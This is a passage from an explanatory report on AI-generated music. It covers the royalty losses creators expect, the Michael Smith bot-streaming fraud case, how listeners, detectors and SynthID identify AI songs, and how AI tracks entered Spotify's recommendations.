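The respondents are about 1.5% of the more than 180,000 songwriters, composers and publishers whom PRS represents. If members with strong feelings about AI were more likely to reply, the survey overstates the worry. PRS also had a political purpose. It published the results while British ministers were preparing their plans for AI and copyright, and CMU's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) described the survey as an attempt to pressure them. Even so, 79% is a large majority, and the survey is evidence of what musicians expected in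 2025.

### The forecast of a 24% loss

CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, supplied the other percentage. Its member societies, of which PRS is typical, collect royalties for songwriters, composers and other authors. CISAC commissioned the forecast from a consulting firm, PMP Strategy, and announced the result in CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). The method, which PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) sets out in detail, had four steps:

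1. The consultants divided the money that societies collect for music into streams of income, such as digital services, television and radio, and live and background music.
2. They projected each stream to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist, using past growth and current payment rules.
3. They estimated how much of each stream AI-generated music would replace. The rate was 30% for digital income and about 22% for television and radio and for live and background music.
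4. They added up the losses, which came to €4 billion in 2028, or 24% of that year's income, and €10 billion over five years.

The result depends heavily on the replacement rates, which came from interviews and workshops with about 50 industry professionals between July and September 2024. The participants know the business well, but they could only estimate how much music AI would replace four years later. Some of them worked for the collecting societies, which were campaigning for stricter rules on AI. Deezer often repeats the forecast in its announcements about AI music, but it also took part in the study, as Wendel acknowledged, so it isn't an independent source for the number.

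The 24% is a shortfall from the roughly €16 billion that societies would collect for music in 2028 without AI, not a fall from today's income. Subtracting the €4 billion shortfall leaves about €12 billion, close to the €12.59 billion that societies collected for music in 2024, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025). The forecast therefore amounts to several years without growth, which inflation would turn into a loss in real terms.

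The consultants assumed that AI-generated music would earn about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and about 20% in 2028. On Deezer it gets 1–3% of streams, and most of those may earn nothing because they are fraudulent. The forecast looks too high so far, although Deezer's refusal to recommend AI-generated tracks also keeps their share down.

The forecast is also limited to money that passes through collecting societies. It omits performers' royalties from record labels, ticket sales and composers' fees for commissioned work, so the true loss could exceed €4 billion even if some of the replacement rates are too high.

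### Revenue since the forecast

Three sets of industry figures published in 2026 all show growth. AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026) gives revenue from recorded music, as counted by the record companies' trade body. *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing* (Schlinger, 2026) reports an estimate by the research company MIDiA for music publishers, which manage songwriters' rights. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) gives the collecting societies' own results.

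| Income | Latest annual figure | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | $31.7 billion | Up 6.4% |
| Music publishers | $12.2 billion | Up almost 10% |
| Collecting societies, all art forms | €15.5 billion | Up 11.3% |
| Collecting societies, digital music | €6.57 billion | Up 27.9% |
| Collecting societies, live and background music | €3.87 billion | Up 7.7% |
| Collecting societies, music on television and radio | €3.31 billion | Down about 3% |

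CISAC's figures overstate the societies' growth because they include the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) for the first time. The MLC, an American non-profit that collects songwriters' royalties from streaming services, accounts for about 52% of the increase, but it was already collecting that money before CISAC started counting it. Without the MLC, the societies' income rose by roughly 5.4%, a little less than in 2023 or 2024, and their digital music income rose by about 12%, assuming all the MLC's money belongs in that category. PMP Strategy expected AI to do the most damage to digital music income.

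That is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the forecast. According to PMP Strategy, AI would reduce creators' share of the streaming market from 8.2% to 7.5% in 2025. In a €43 billion market, that is a loss of about €0.3 billion, which ordinary growth in digital income could easily mask. The consultants expected most of the losses later, with €4 billion of the €10 billion coming in 2028 alone.

The fall in television and radio income does not prove an AI effect either. Broadcasters may have replaced some composers' music with generated tracks, but audiences have also been moving to streaming for years, which would reduce this income even without AI.

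A total also doesn't show who received the money. If a few stars and their publishers earned much more while thousands of composers lost a little, the figures in the table would still show growth.

### How AI tracks take money from a royalty pool

Streaming services usually pay a fixed percentage of their revenue into separate royalty pools for songwriters and recording artists. A track's payment from each pool depends on its share of all streams, so no track earns a set amount per play.

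Suppose a streaming service divides a monthly pool of €1,000,000 among 100 million streams, 2% of which are of AI-generated tracks. If it pays for every stream, each is worth one cent and the AI tracks earn €20,000. If it recognises 85% of the AI streams as fraudulent and excludes them, 300,000 AI streams remain in a total of 98.3 million, and each stream is worth slightly more.

| | Service pays for every stream | Service excludes 85% of AI streams |
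|---|---|---|
| Streams that count | 100 million | 98.3 million |
| AI streams among them | 2 million | 300,000 |
| Payment to AI tracks | €20,000 | About €3,050 |
| Payment to human artists | €980,000 | About €996,950 |

The €17,000 difference between the columns exists only if the service catches the fraud. Deezer put the fraudulent share of AI streams in 2025 at "up to 85%", so the second column is a favourable case. With less fraud, the service would exclude fewer AI streams, and AI tracks would legitimately earn more.

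People sometimes argue that AI music harms nobody if its listeners would not have played anything else. For a fixed pool, that is wrong. There are two possibilities:

- **The AI streams replaced human ones.** Without AI, human artists would have had all 100 million streams and the whole €1,000,000. With AI, they have 98 million streams at one cent each, or €980,000.
- **The AI streams came on top.** Without AI, there would have been 98 million streams, all human, and they would have shared the whole €1,000,000 at about 1.02 cents each. With AI, the same 98 million streams earn one cent each, which is again €980,000.

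If a pool *P* covers *H* human streams and *A* AI streams, human artists receive *P* × *H* / (*H* + *A*). They lose the rest, *P* × *A* / (*H* + *A*), which goes to the AI tracks. Their combined loss does not depend on where the AI streams came from.

How much an individual artist loses depends heavily on whether AI streams add to human streams or replace them. If they add to them, every artist loses 2%, so one with 98,000 streams would get €980 instead of €1,000. If they replace human streams, the loss falls on the musicians whose tracks people would otherwise have played. PMP Strategy expected this mostly in playlists for a mood or activity, such as morning coffee or running, where listeners pay less attention to who made the music. A pianist who records music for studying could lose much of their income while a rock band loses nothing.

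The calculation assumes that AI music does not change the size of the pool. If AI music attracted new subscribers, human artists would break even once the pool had grown by about 2.04%. If it drove subscribers away, human artists would lose more than the AI share.

### Michael Smith's bots

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, began his streaming fraud in 2017, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). He set up the bots before he had the songs they would play. He bought email addresses in bulk, used them to open thousands of streaming accounts under invented names, and ran the accounts on rented cloud computers. He favoured family plans because they cost less per user.

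In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of his streaming income. His 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams in total. At half a cent a stream, he would earn $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

His own catalogue was too small to spread the plays across. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue, then offered other musicians fake streams in return for payment or a share of their royalties, but he still didn't have enough songs. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote to a partner.

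Smith solved this problem with AI. From 2018, the chief executive of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, which the executive called "instant music". Under a contract from February 2019, the company would provide between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would pay it $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was more. The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names. Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as Calm Baseball and Calorie Screams.

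By June 2019 he was earning about $110,000 a month. In one month of 2023, his bots played AI-generated tracks 80.9 million times, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

Prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud and money laundering in September 2024, according to CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi-million dollar streaming fraud*. He later pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Smith's conviction was the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States, though Denmark had already convicted one, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes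 eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

Reports of the case give different sums. Smith boasted in February 2024 of $12 million in royalties since 2019, and the indictment alleged more than $10 million. In his plea agreement he gave up $8,091,843.64, the amount reported in *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026). The gap may partly reflect his partners' cuts, since two of them were each taking 10% in 2019.

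Smith's lawyers argued that he had hardly affected any artists or songwriters, but prosecutors and industry groups disagreed. The loss was real, because the money came out of pools that belonged to other people, but it was spread over about seven years and a very large number of musicians. Streaming brought in about $22 billion of recorded music revenue in 2025, and the $8 million Smith took averages about 0.005% of that per year. Some of the money also went back to the services, because he bought subscriptions for his bots, for which he had put $1.3 million on debit cards.

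Smith's scheme ended two years before Google released Lyria 3 Pro. The Justice Department's announcement called the fraud "super intelligence-assisted", an inflated description given that his supply of songs began in 2018. Smith needed many songs but no human listeners, so the AI of 2018 was good enough. Better songs and lower prices in 2026 make such a scheme cheaper, but a fraudster still has to obtain accounts and avoid detection.

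### Music for adverts, games and videos

A composer who writes a jingle usually gets a fee from one customer. If the customer generates the jingle with AI instead, the composer loses the whole fee rather than a tiny share of a royalty pool. The same can happen with library music, the ready-made tracks that advertisers and video makers license. Streaming services don't count these losses, and composers may never learn about the jobs they missed.

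Google targets this market with two of its channels for Lyria 3 Pro, Google Vids and Vertex AI. No composer could match the eight cents a song that Google charged developers.

EMARKETER's *Google’s Lyria 3 could disrupt stock music and licensing markets* suggested that brands might use even the earlier model, which makes 30-second tracks, instead of hiring musicians, licensing songs from labels or using stock tracks. The market research company cited a HubSpot finding that a third of marketers worldwide had used voice or music generators. That figure doesn't separate music from synthetic voices, and marketers who have tried a generator may still be paying composers.

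PMP Strategy expected music libraries to change faster than streaming. It forecast that AI-generated music would account for about 60% of libraries' revenue by 2028, three times its expected share of traditional streaming revenue. It expected mainly lower-budget productions to use generated music, to cut costs, while high-budget projects that need famous names would continue to hire composers. Libraries could also generate tracks themselves to enlarge their catalogues and lower their prices, which might keep their customers but cost their composers their income. The stock suppliers Artlist and Freepik were already among Google's customers.

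The forecast's €4 billion figure includes royalties that collecting societies would lose when a broadcaster or shop plays generated music, but not the upfront fees for commissioned work. Those fees may be the larger part of an advertising composer's income.

Many generated soundtracks, however, do not replace paid work. Meta has offered free music for social media posts since 2017, and people who make videos for friends or colleagues were unlikely to hire anyone. Sellers of inexpensive tracks probably lose the most, because their buyers care about price and only need a suitable track.

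The *Brave New World?* report, covered in Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*, found that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI, and that AI had affected 58% of photographers. These figures are self-reported, and an illustrator can't always know why a client stopped calling, but they concern particular jobs. The figure for musicians measures worry instead, with almost three quarters believing that unregulated AI threatened their ability to make a living. Asking composers of library music a similar question, how many commissions they had lost and at what fee, would reveal more about Lyria 3 Pro than another survey of worries.

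### Can cheap tools create work?

Cheap generators also help people who could not otherwise make or buy music. The News International, despite its alarming headline, wrote that AI "clearly lowers barriers to music production and distribution". EMARKETER thought Lyria 3 could lead to more original soundtracks for short videos, but also expected more slop. A café owner who could never afford a composer can generate a jingle without depriving any composer of a fee.

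Some people who make music with AI also earn money from it. Boomy, a company whose users had generated 14.4 million songs by 2023, releases their songs on streaming services and gives them 80% of the royalties, according to PMP Strategy. But these royalties come out of the same pool as everyone else's, so they leave less for other artists unless the service's revenue also grows.

Although it was working for the collecting societies, PMP Strategy expected AI music to bring some growth. It forecast that new kinds of AI music service would add about €1.4 billion to the streaming market in 2028, while about €10 billion of AI music's revenue would replace revenue from human works, or roughly seven euros replaced for every euro added. That ratio is no more certain than the rest of the forecast.

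The argument about new work is more persuasive for professional musicians who use AI as an aid. In *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, Inglis (2026) introduced a survey of music professionals by asking whether generators would make conventional production redundant or whether assistive tools would let producers work "faster, better and smarter". John Mottram, PRS for Music's strategy chief, said music creators were already using AI to enhance their creativity, but in the same statement he accused technology companies of building services to replace them. Yung Spielburg's score for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* is an example of such use, since the film still had a composer.

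A composer who finishes a soundtrack in half the time can accept more jobs if more are available. If all composers work faster, customers will probably expect to pay less, and some will do the work themselves with the same tools. The companies that sell the tools can gain whether or not composers do. PMP Strategy expected these companies' revenue from music to grow from about €0.1 billion in 2023 to €4 billion in 2028.

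## Can listeners or software tell that a song was made by AI?

Most listeners can't reliably pick out an AI-generated song, although the often-quoted figure of 97% is a poor measure of how often they are wrong. Software does far better on music similar to its training data. The best detectors made almost no mistakes on such music in published tests, but some failed badly when the generator or the human music was new to them. There appears to be no published test of any detector on a large set of Lyria 3 Pro songs.

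Google's SynthID watermark can identify Lyria's output without guesswork, but reading it requires Google's tools. No streaming service appears to have announced that it checks for the watermark.

### What the 97% test measured

Deezer commissioned the test from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 9,000 adults in October 2025. Participants were aged 18 to 65 and lived in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. They each heard three tracks, two made by AI and one by people, and had to decide whether each track was fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock music and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

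Deezer announced that 97% of the participants "failed" but did not say what counted as passing. Participants probably had to label all three songs correctly, in which case the 97% would be the share who made at least one mistake.

Someone who couldn't hear a difference and guessed at random for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Only 3% of the participants did, so as a group they did much worse than chance. Being unable to hear a difference can't explain this by itself.

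The most likely explanation is that people assume a song was made by a human unless something sounds wrong. Suppose listeners hear no difference and call any song AI-generated with probability *p*. They would label both AI songs and the human song correctly with probability *p*² × (1 − *p*), which is 12.5% if *p* is 0.5 but only about 3% if *p* is 0.19. The result is therefore what we would expect if people could not tell the songs apart and called about one in five AI-generated.

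Alternatively, the two AI songs may have been unusually convincing, or a recording from 1970 may have sounded odd to younger listeners. If the questionnaire offered a "don't know" option, anyone who chose it would also have failed. The share of correct answers for each song would help show which explanation is right, but Deezer's announcement does not include it.

The test is good evidence that a convincing AI song can go unnoticed. It does not show that AI songs fool people 97% of the time, and because it used three rock tracks, it is weak evidence about other kinds of music. It also took place four months before Google released Lyria 3. Even so, the 97% figure has spread well beyond the press. *Beyond Artifacts* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to develop detection software, and Deezer uses it the same way in *Detect AI music*, the sales page for its detector.

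### A controlled listening experiment

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative experiment at a Brazilian university in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired each song collected from Suno users' Reddit posts with one by an independent human artist. The human songs came from a 2019 collection, which predates commercial song generators.

Each pair contained one AI-generated song. Participants could answer that AI had made the first song, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. The researchers paired some songs at random and others because they sounded alike. They analysed 1,232 answers from 308 people.

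When participants picked one song in a pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is statistically no better than guessing. For pairs of similar songs, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Similar pairs are probably easier because the genre and instruments match, leaving fewer differences to distract the listener. Spotify users rarely hear an AI song next to a similar human one, so their situation is closer to the random pairs.

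These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which participants chose "both", "neither" or "can't tell", all of which were wrong. Counting them lowers the share of correct answers from 60% to about a third. Deezer's 97% similarly depends on the scoring rule, so it matters that the announcement omits the rule.

Participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years and those who already knew about AI music services were more likely to be right, while older participants did worse. In their comments, participants wrote mostly about the vocals and lyrics, often describing a song as artificial, generic or robotic.

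Those clues may not last. The Suno songs dated from July 2023 to February 2025, and generators have improved since. Many listeners looked for signs of AI in the singing, and Google advertised more expressive singing as an improvement in Lyria 3.5. The participants were also more attentive than an average audience, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognise the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a final check.

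Listeners who can't tell that a song was made by AI don't necessarily like it, but Figueiredo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists.

### What listeners want and what is in their playlists

In November 2026, Deezer published a second Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in the same eight countries. Of those surveyed, 80% wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 69% saw fully AI-generated music as a threat to artists' livelihoods, compared with 70% a year earlier.

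Opinion changed more in the United States. The share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for making music fell 17 percentage points to 37%, close to the eight-country average of 35%. The share who expected it to reduce creativity rose four points to 69%. The share who thought AI would play a significant part in music creation fell 11 points to 51%. Deezer also counted this fall as negative, but respondents were making a prediction, and people who dislike AI may still expect it to become important.

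People who want labels do not necessarily reject the music. Among streaming users, 61% would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, and 41% would like to filter such songs out. Many also distinguish between uses of AI. Forty-five percent of respondents found it acceptable for their favourite artist to produce, mix or master tracks with AI, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement.

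Deezer reported that 74% of streaming users surveyed thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but that 57% of people "actually do" have some. If both percentages described the same people, at least 31% would be mistaken.

The two figures cover different people, though. The 74% comes from the survey, and the 57% comes from Deezer's scan of the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October. These new users may not be typical. Since June, Deezer has offered a free online tool that checks playlists on 20 platforms for AI music. Someone who finds an AI song that way has a reason to switch to Deezer, which would raise the 57% figure.

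One AI song among thousands is also enough to meet the threshold, which makes the 57% sensitive to false alarms. Deezer's detector wrongly flags less than 0.01% of human recordings, according to the company's sales page. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, nearly one in ten people with 1,000 human-made songs and no AI music would have at least one flagged song. If it were 0.1%, more than six in ten would.

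Deezer benefits from these figures because it sells detection software and competes with Spotify. Deezer's (2026) announcement of its free checker ends with instructions for moving a music library to Deezer. The company also sponsored an article about its detector, Clubic's *IA dans la musique* (2026), which offers readers a three-month free trial. Ipsos is an established pollster, so there is little reason to doubt the survey's percentages. The scan deserves more caution because Deezer ran it with its own product.

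### How SynthID marks a song

Songs from Lyria 3.5 carry SynthID, as do those from Lyria 3 Pro, according to The News International's *Google launches Lyria 3.5* (2026). In *Explaining SynthID*, Rijo (2026) writes that the audio mark is a signal in the sound wave itself, not in the metadata, the accompanying information about the song that a platform may remove during an upload. Only a matching decoder can find the mark.

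A positive SynthID result shows that the audio came from Google or from another company that uses SynthID, such as OpenAI or ElevenLabs, which had both adopted it by May 2026. A negative result is much less informative, because the song could be human-made, come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or be a Lyria song whose watermark no longer survives.

Finding a watermark in a song doesn't show how much of the work a person did. The watermark in a backing track from Flow Music may still be detectable after a musician has sung over it, so a service that labelled every watermarked song "fully AI-generated" would sometimes be wrong.

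Google fully opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), Google described the detector as a standalone platform for recognising content made with its own AI or its partners' tools. Users upload a file through a web browser, and the site accepts MP3, WAV and FLAC audio, according to *AI生成コンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector（synthid.com）」一般公開* (石井, 2026), a report on the Japanese technology blog Jetstream.

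Google does not appear to have published figures on how often SynthID is wrong about music. For images, Rijo reports that a version for outside partners recognised 99.72% of marked pictures after various kinds of editing, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but these results are weak evidence of its accuracy on songs.

Many other audio watermarks survive ordinary processing but are vulnerable to neural codecs, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), which suggests where problems might arise. A neural codec is software that compresses a recording into a code and then generates the sound again from that code. The new version can sound much the same but lose the watermark.

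Some watermarks survive re-encoding much better than others. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), repeated re-encoding left one existing watermark detectable in only 11.2% of cases, while the paper's proposed method remained detectable in 89.3%. Neither paper reports results for SynthID, so its resistance to such treatment remains an open question.

### How AI detectors find traces in the audio

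An AI detector looks for unintended traces that a song generator leaves in its audio, so it needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator. Many of these traces come from the last stage of making a song, when a decoder turns compact data into sound.

The decoder produces many more values per second than it receives, usually in several steps. These steps create faint peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Deezer's research department, explains that the positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design and not on the music it was trained on.

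For example, suppose the final step of an imaginary decoder turns 11,025 values a second into 44,100. It can leave a peak at 11,025 Hz, a very high pitch but one that many people can hear. Another appears at 22,050 Hz, beyond the range of human hearing. The peaks are usually too faint to notice under the music. A simple detector finds them in three steps:

1. It averages the strength of each frequency over the whole excerpt, so that notes and drum beats blur together while a constant peak remains.
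2. It subtracts the smooth background, which leaves the narrow peaks.
3. It compares their pattern with the patterns it has learned from known AI songs.

Other detectors are not based on this theory. Their developers train a neural network on many human and AI songs to find differences between them. The network may pick up clues that nobody has thought of, but it is harder to explain why it flagged a particular song, which matters to a musician who wants to appeal a wrong decision.

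*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), a paper by Deezer's researchers, describes a weakness in both kinds of detector. A detector may learn the traces of the generators in its training data and treat everything else as human, without learning what human music is like. It then mistakes a song from a new generator for human music because the song lacks those traces.

### How often detectors are wrong

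Deezer estimates that its detector misses two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. At that rate, it would miss about 180 of the nearly 90,000 AI tracks that the service receives each day. Deezer's announcement does not describe the songs it used for this estimate. The company also cannot easily count the AI tracks it misses among real uploads, because it has not recognised them as AI.

The best independent comparison is *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 detectors on human recordings and on songs from ten generators, including Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria RealTime. The table shows five of the detectors. Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI are commercial products. Liu and colleagues trained the other three themselves. AST and ResNet18 are neural networks, and "Deezer's method" is a technique that Deezer's researchers published.

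| Detector | AI songs missed | Human songs wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar human songs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Deezer's method | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Ircam Amplify | 28.9% | 9.0% | Not tested |
| Resemble AI | 35.3% | 70.8% | Not tested |

The last column gives reason to doubt claims of near-perfect accuracy. ResNet18 made almost no mistakes on songs from the collections it had trained on. Liu and colleagues then tested it on human recordings from a different archive, all uploaded before 2010, and it classified most of them as AI-generated. A streaming service that used such a detector would wrongly accuse thousands of real musicians of releasing AI-generated songs.

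Deezer's method raised the fewest false alarms on unfamiliar music, but its error rates were far above those the company advertises. Part of the gap arose because the test used ten-second excerpts. With 30 seconds of audio, the method missed 1.2% of AI songs and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones. The detector Deezer uses in practice may also be better than the published method, because the company has more data and can keep adding to it.

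Editing makes detection harder. After conversion to MP3, Deezer's method missed 12.3% of AI songs and AST missed 24.9%. After changes to pitch and speed, Deezer's method missed 93.6% and AST missed 4.2%. Changing the speed moves all the peaks to new frequencies, so a detector that relies on fixed peak positions no longer finds them. People often make such edits for innocent reasons, such as fitting a song to a short video, so an altered speed doesn't prove that someone wanted to avoid detection.

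Dugelay and colleagues have proposed a detector that handles speed changes. If a song plays 10% faster, every peak's frequency rises by 10%, so the ratios between peaks stay the same. The detector slides the known pattern up and down the frequency scale until it fits, and can also estimate the size of the speed change. It remained nearly perfect on speed-altered songs from Suno and Udio. The researchers do not claim the same protection against other kinds of editing.

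New generators are a more persistent problem. Han and colleagues tested SpecTTTra, a detector that had scored 99% on songs from an early version of Suno. On songs from eight newer models, its scores ranged from 2.2% to 93.8%. Their own detector, which analyses a song's singing, sound effects and structure, did considerably better than earlier ones. These features may change less between generators than the traces left by a particular decoder, though a better generator could imitate the features.

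### Can a streaming service recognise a Lyria song?

Deezer has not said whether its detector recognises Lyria, but Wendel wrote in October 2026 that the company could add practically any generator if it had examples. The results for Lyria RealTime suggest that those examples matter a great deal. Deezer's method missed 15.6% of Lyria RealTime songs when Liu and colleagues included the generator's songs in the training data, and 97.3% when they did not.

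Lyria RealTime, which makes instrumental music as the user listens, is a different model from Lyria 3 Pro and uses another technique, so its traces may be different. The only published result for Lyria 3 seems to be in *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, by Bordovský, an independent researcher who trained a detector on songs from twelve other generators. That detector rated a Lyria 3 track "100% human", and a second detector of a different design rated it 79.4% human. One track is weak evidence, but the result fits the pattern for unfamiliar generators.

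Nothing suggests that Lyria is especially hard to detect once a detector has been trained on it. After training on other Lyria RealTime songs, AST and ResNet18 recognised practically every one they were tested on, and ResNet18 did so even without that training. Dugelay and colleagues used 5,000 AI songs from each generator, and the same number from Lyria 3 Pro would have cost only $400, at eight cents a song. Their paper mentions "Producer", apparently Google's ProducerAI, as a popular song generator, so at least some of Deezer's researchers know about the tool. Deezer has therefore probably had the means and a reason to train its detector on Lyria.

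SynthID would be more direct, because a service wouldn't have to keep up with every change to Google's decoder. The adopters that Rijo names put the mark on content they generate, and none of them is mainly a music streaming service. Uploading files to a public website would be impractical for a company like Deezer, which receives well over 100,000 tracks a day. It would need an automated connection to Google's decoder, and there appears to be no public record of a streaming service having one.

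YouTube is the obvious candidate to use SynthID, since Google owns both. A distributor such as Believe could also use it to check its own software's results on songs from Flow Music, and to clear a song that the software had wrongly attributed to a generator Believe blocks.

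## How did AI-generated songs get into Spotify's recommendations, and what have services changed?

AI-generated songs most likely got into Spotify's recommendations because its software learns from what people play, and play records do not show who made a song. Subscribers were already complaining about them in August 2024, a year and a half before Google released Lyria 3. Nobody appears to have traced any of the songs in these complaints to Lyria.

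When Lyria 3 Pro came out in March 2026, Spotify said it neither promoted nor penalised songs made with AI. In September it began putting an "AI Persona" badge on the profiles of artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated, and leaving their music out of recommendations. The badge doesn't depend on how the music is made, so a real person can release songs made entirely with Lyria and Spotify may still recommend them. Deezer, YouTube and Tidal judge the music rather than the artist's identity, but a record company's leaked study found popular AI-generated songs without labels on all these services in December.

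### What listeners complained about

Most complaints were about Discover Weekly, a playlist Spotify compiles for each user every Monday. TechRadar's *AI music is flooding Spotify, and subscribers are furious*, online by late February 2026, collected Reddit posts from paying subscribers who kept finding AI-generated songs there and in Release Radar, a playlist of new releases. They wanted a filter to identify the songs. The writer had not encountered the problem.

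None of the launch reviews of Lyria 3 Pro appears to have made this complaint. Engadget came closest, but it covered uploads and deletions. The timeliest criticism came two days after the release in TIME's *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back* (Chow, 2026), which does not mention Lyria. Ormella, a British indie folk singer, told Chow that AI songs were replacing real artists' songs on popular playlists. A month later, Donaldson (2026) wrote in *Spotify Doesn't Want to Get Rid of the AI Slop* that it had become hard to find a playlist of lo-fi music, a mellow style many people play while working, without AI-generated tracks.

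Many of the songs cannot have come from Lyria 3, because listeners were complaining about them before its release in February 2026. Futurism's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies* found an August 2024 thread on Spotify's forum. It also quoted a subscriber who had counted four AI-generated songs among the first five in one week's Discover Weekly. Later complaints could involve Lyria, but the people who made them did not know which generator had produced the songs.

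They also could not always be sure that a song was AI-generated. Donaldson claimed to recognise such music "from a mile away", partly from the uncanny pictures that came with it. A subscriber on the Spotify Community forum advised others to check whether an artist's profile picture and album covers all looked AI-generated. But a musician who can't afford a designer might also use AI-generated pictures, and most people are poor at recognising convincing AI songs by ear. The complaints are good evidence that the problem existed, but nobody appears to have measured how many songs in Discover Weekly were AI-generated.

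### How software can recommend a song without knowing its origin

Part of the problem is that Spotify uses collaborative filtering, according to Headphonesty's *Spotify’s Algorithm Keeps Recommending AI Songs With Hateful Lyrics, Users Report* (2026). This method recommends songs to a person because people with similar habits have played them. A simple version has three steps:

1. The service records which listeners have played which songs.
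2. It calculates how much the audiences of any two songs overlap.
3. It offers each listener new songs whose audiences overlap most with those of the songs they already play.

One common way to measure the overlap is to divide the number of people who played both songs by the square root of the two audience sizes multiplied together. The result is 0 if the songs share no listeners and 1 if they have exactly the same ones. Suppose a human pianist's piece has 400 listeners:

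| Compared with the pianist's piece | Listeners | Also played the pianist's piece | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated piano piece | 100 | 80 | 80 / √(400 × 100) = 0.40 |
| A rock band's song | 400 | 20 | 20 / √(400 × 400) = 0.05 |

The service will offer the AI-generated piece to the pianist's other listeners long before it offers them the rock song. The calculation does not depend on who made the recordings.

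Plays that result from the recommendation then strengthen it. If 80 of the pianist's remaining 320 listeners play the AI-generated piece, it has 180 listeners, 160 of them shared with the pianist, and the similarity rises to about 0.60. Spotify's system is more complicated and also uses other signals, including listeners' feedback. But pleasant background music may do well on those signals too, because people who are working or studying have little reason to skip it.

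A new song has no listeners in common with other songs, so it needs its first plays from somewhere else, such as bots. In the example, 80 fake accounts that played both piano pieces would count the same as 80 real fans unless the service recognised them as fake. Uploaders can also exploit a real musician's audience. In January 2026 someone put an AI-generated song on Ormella's Spotify profile, and her most devoted fans received a notification about it. Chow reports that it got a thousand plays on its first day. The same song had appeared on another singer's pages under different titles.

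Futurism quoted a person who had never seen AI music in their recommendations until a friend sent them some he had made. The person said that after they listened to it, "my recommendations were all AI for my usual genres". Collaborative filtering could produce this result if AI songs already shared many listeners with one another, because it can group songs without any label for what they have in common. It would also explain why the subscriber on Spotify's forum kept getting new AI artists after blocking one, since blocking a profile doesn't remove similar ones.

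Some Reddit users instead believed Spotify was pushing AI music on purpose to avoid paying artists, TechRadar reported. The suspicion has a precedent in Spotify's use of "ghost artists". Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) cites the journalist Liz Pelly's reporting that Spotify commissioned background music from these artists for its playlists and licensed it at a lower royalty rate. One composer, Johan Röhr, has released music under more than 650 names and often appears on Spotify's official playlists.

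There is no comparable evidence for AI music, and the financial motive is weaker than it looks. A service that pays a fixed percentage of its revenue into a royalty pool doesn't save money when a listener plays an AI song instead of a human one, unless the AI song's owner has accepted a lower rate, as with the ghost artists. Collaborative filtering can explain the complaints without any such deal.

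### Spotify's position at the time of the launch

Spotify told TechRadar that it "does not promote or penalize tracks created using AI tools" and does not create or own any music. It said that AI and non-AI music could not always be clearly separated, and that it focused on harmful uses such as spam, impersonation and unauthorised voice cloning. It also supported voluntary disclosure of AI use in song credits.

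This position was consistent with what the subscribers had noticed. If software ranks songs by listening behaviour and the company does not penalise AI, AI songs with the right listening patterns will appear in recommendations. Spotify could truthfully deny promoting AI songs as a category even while its playlists promoted individual AI songs.

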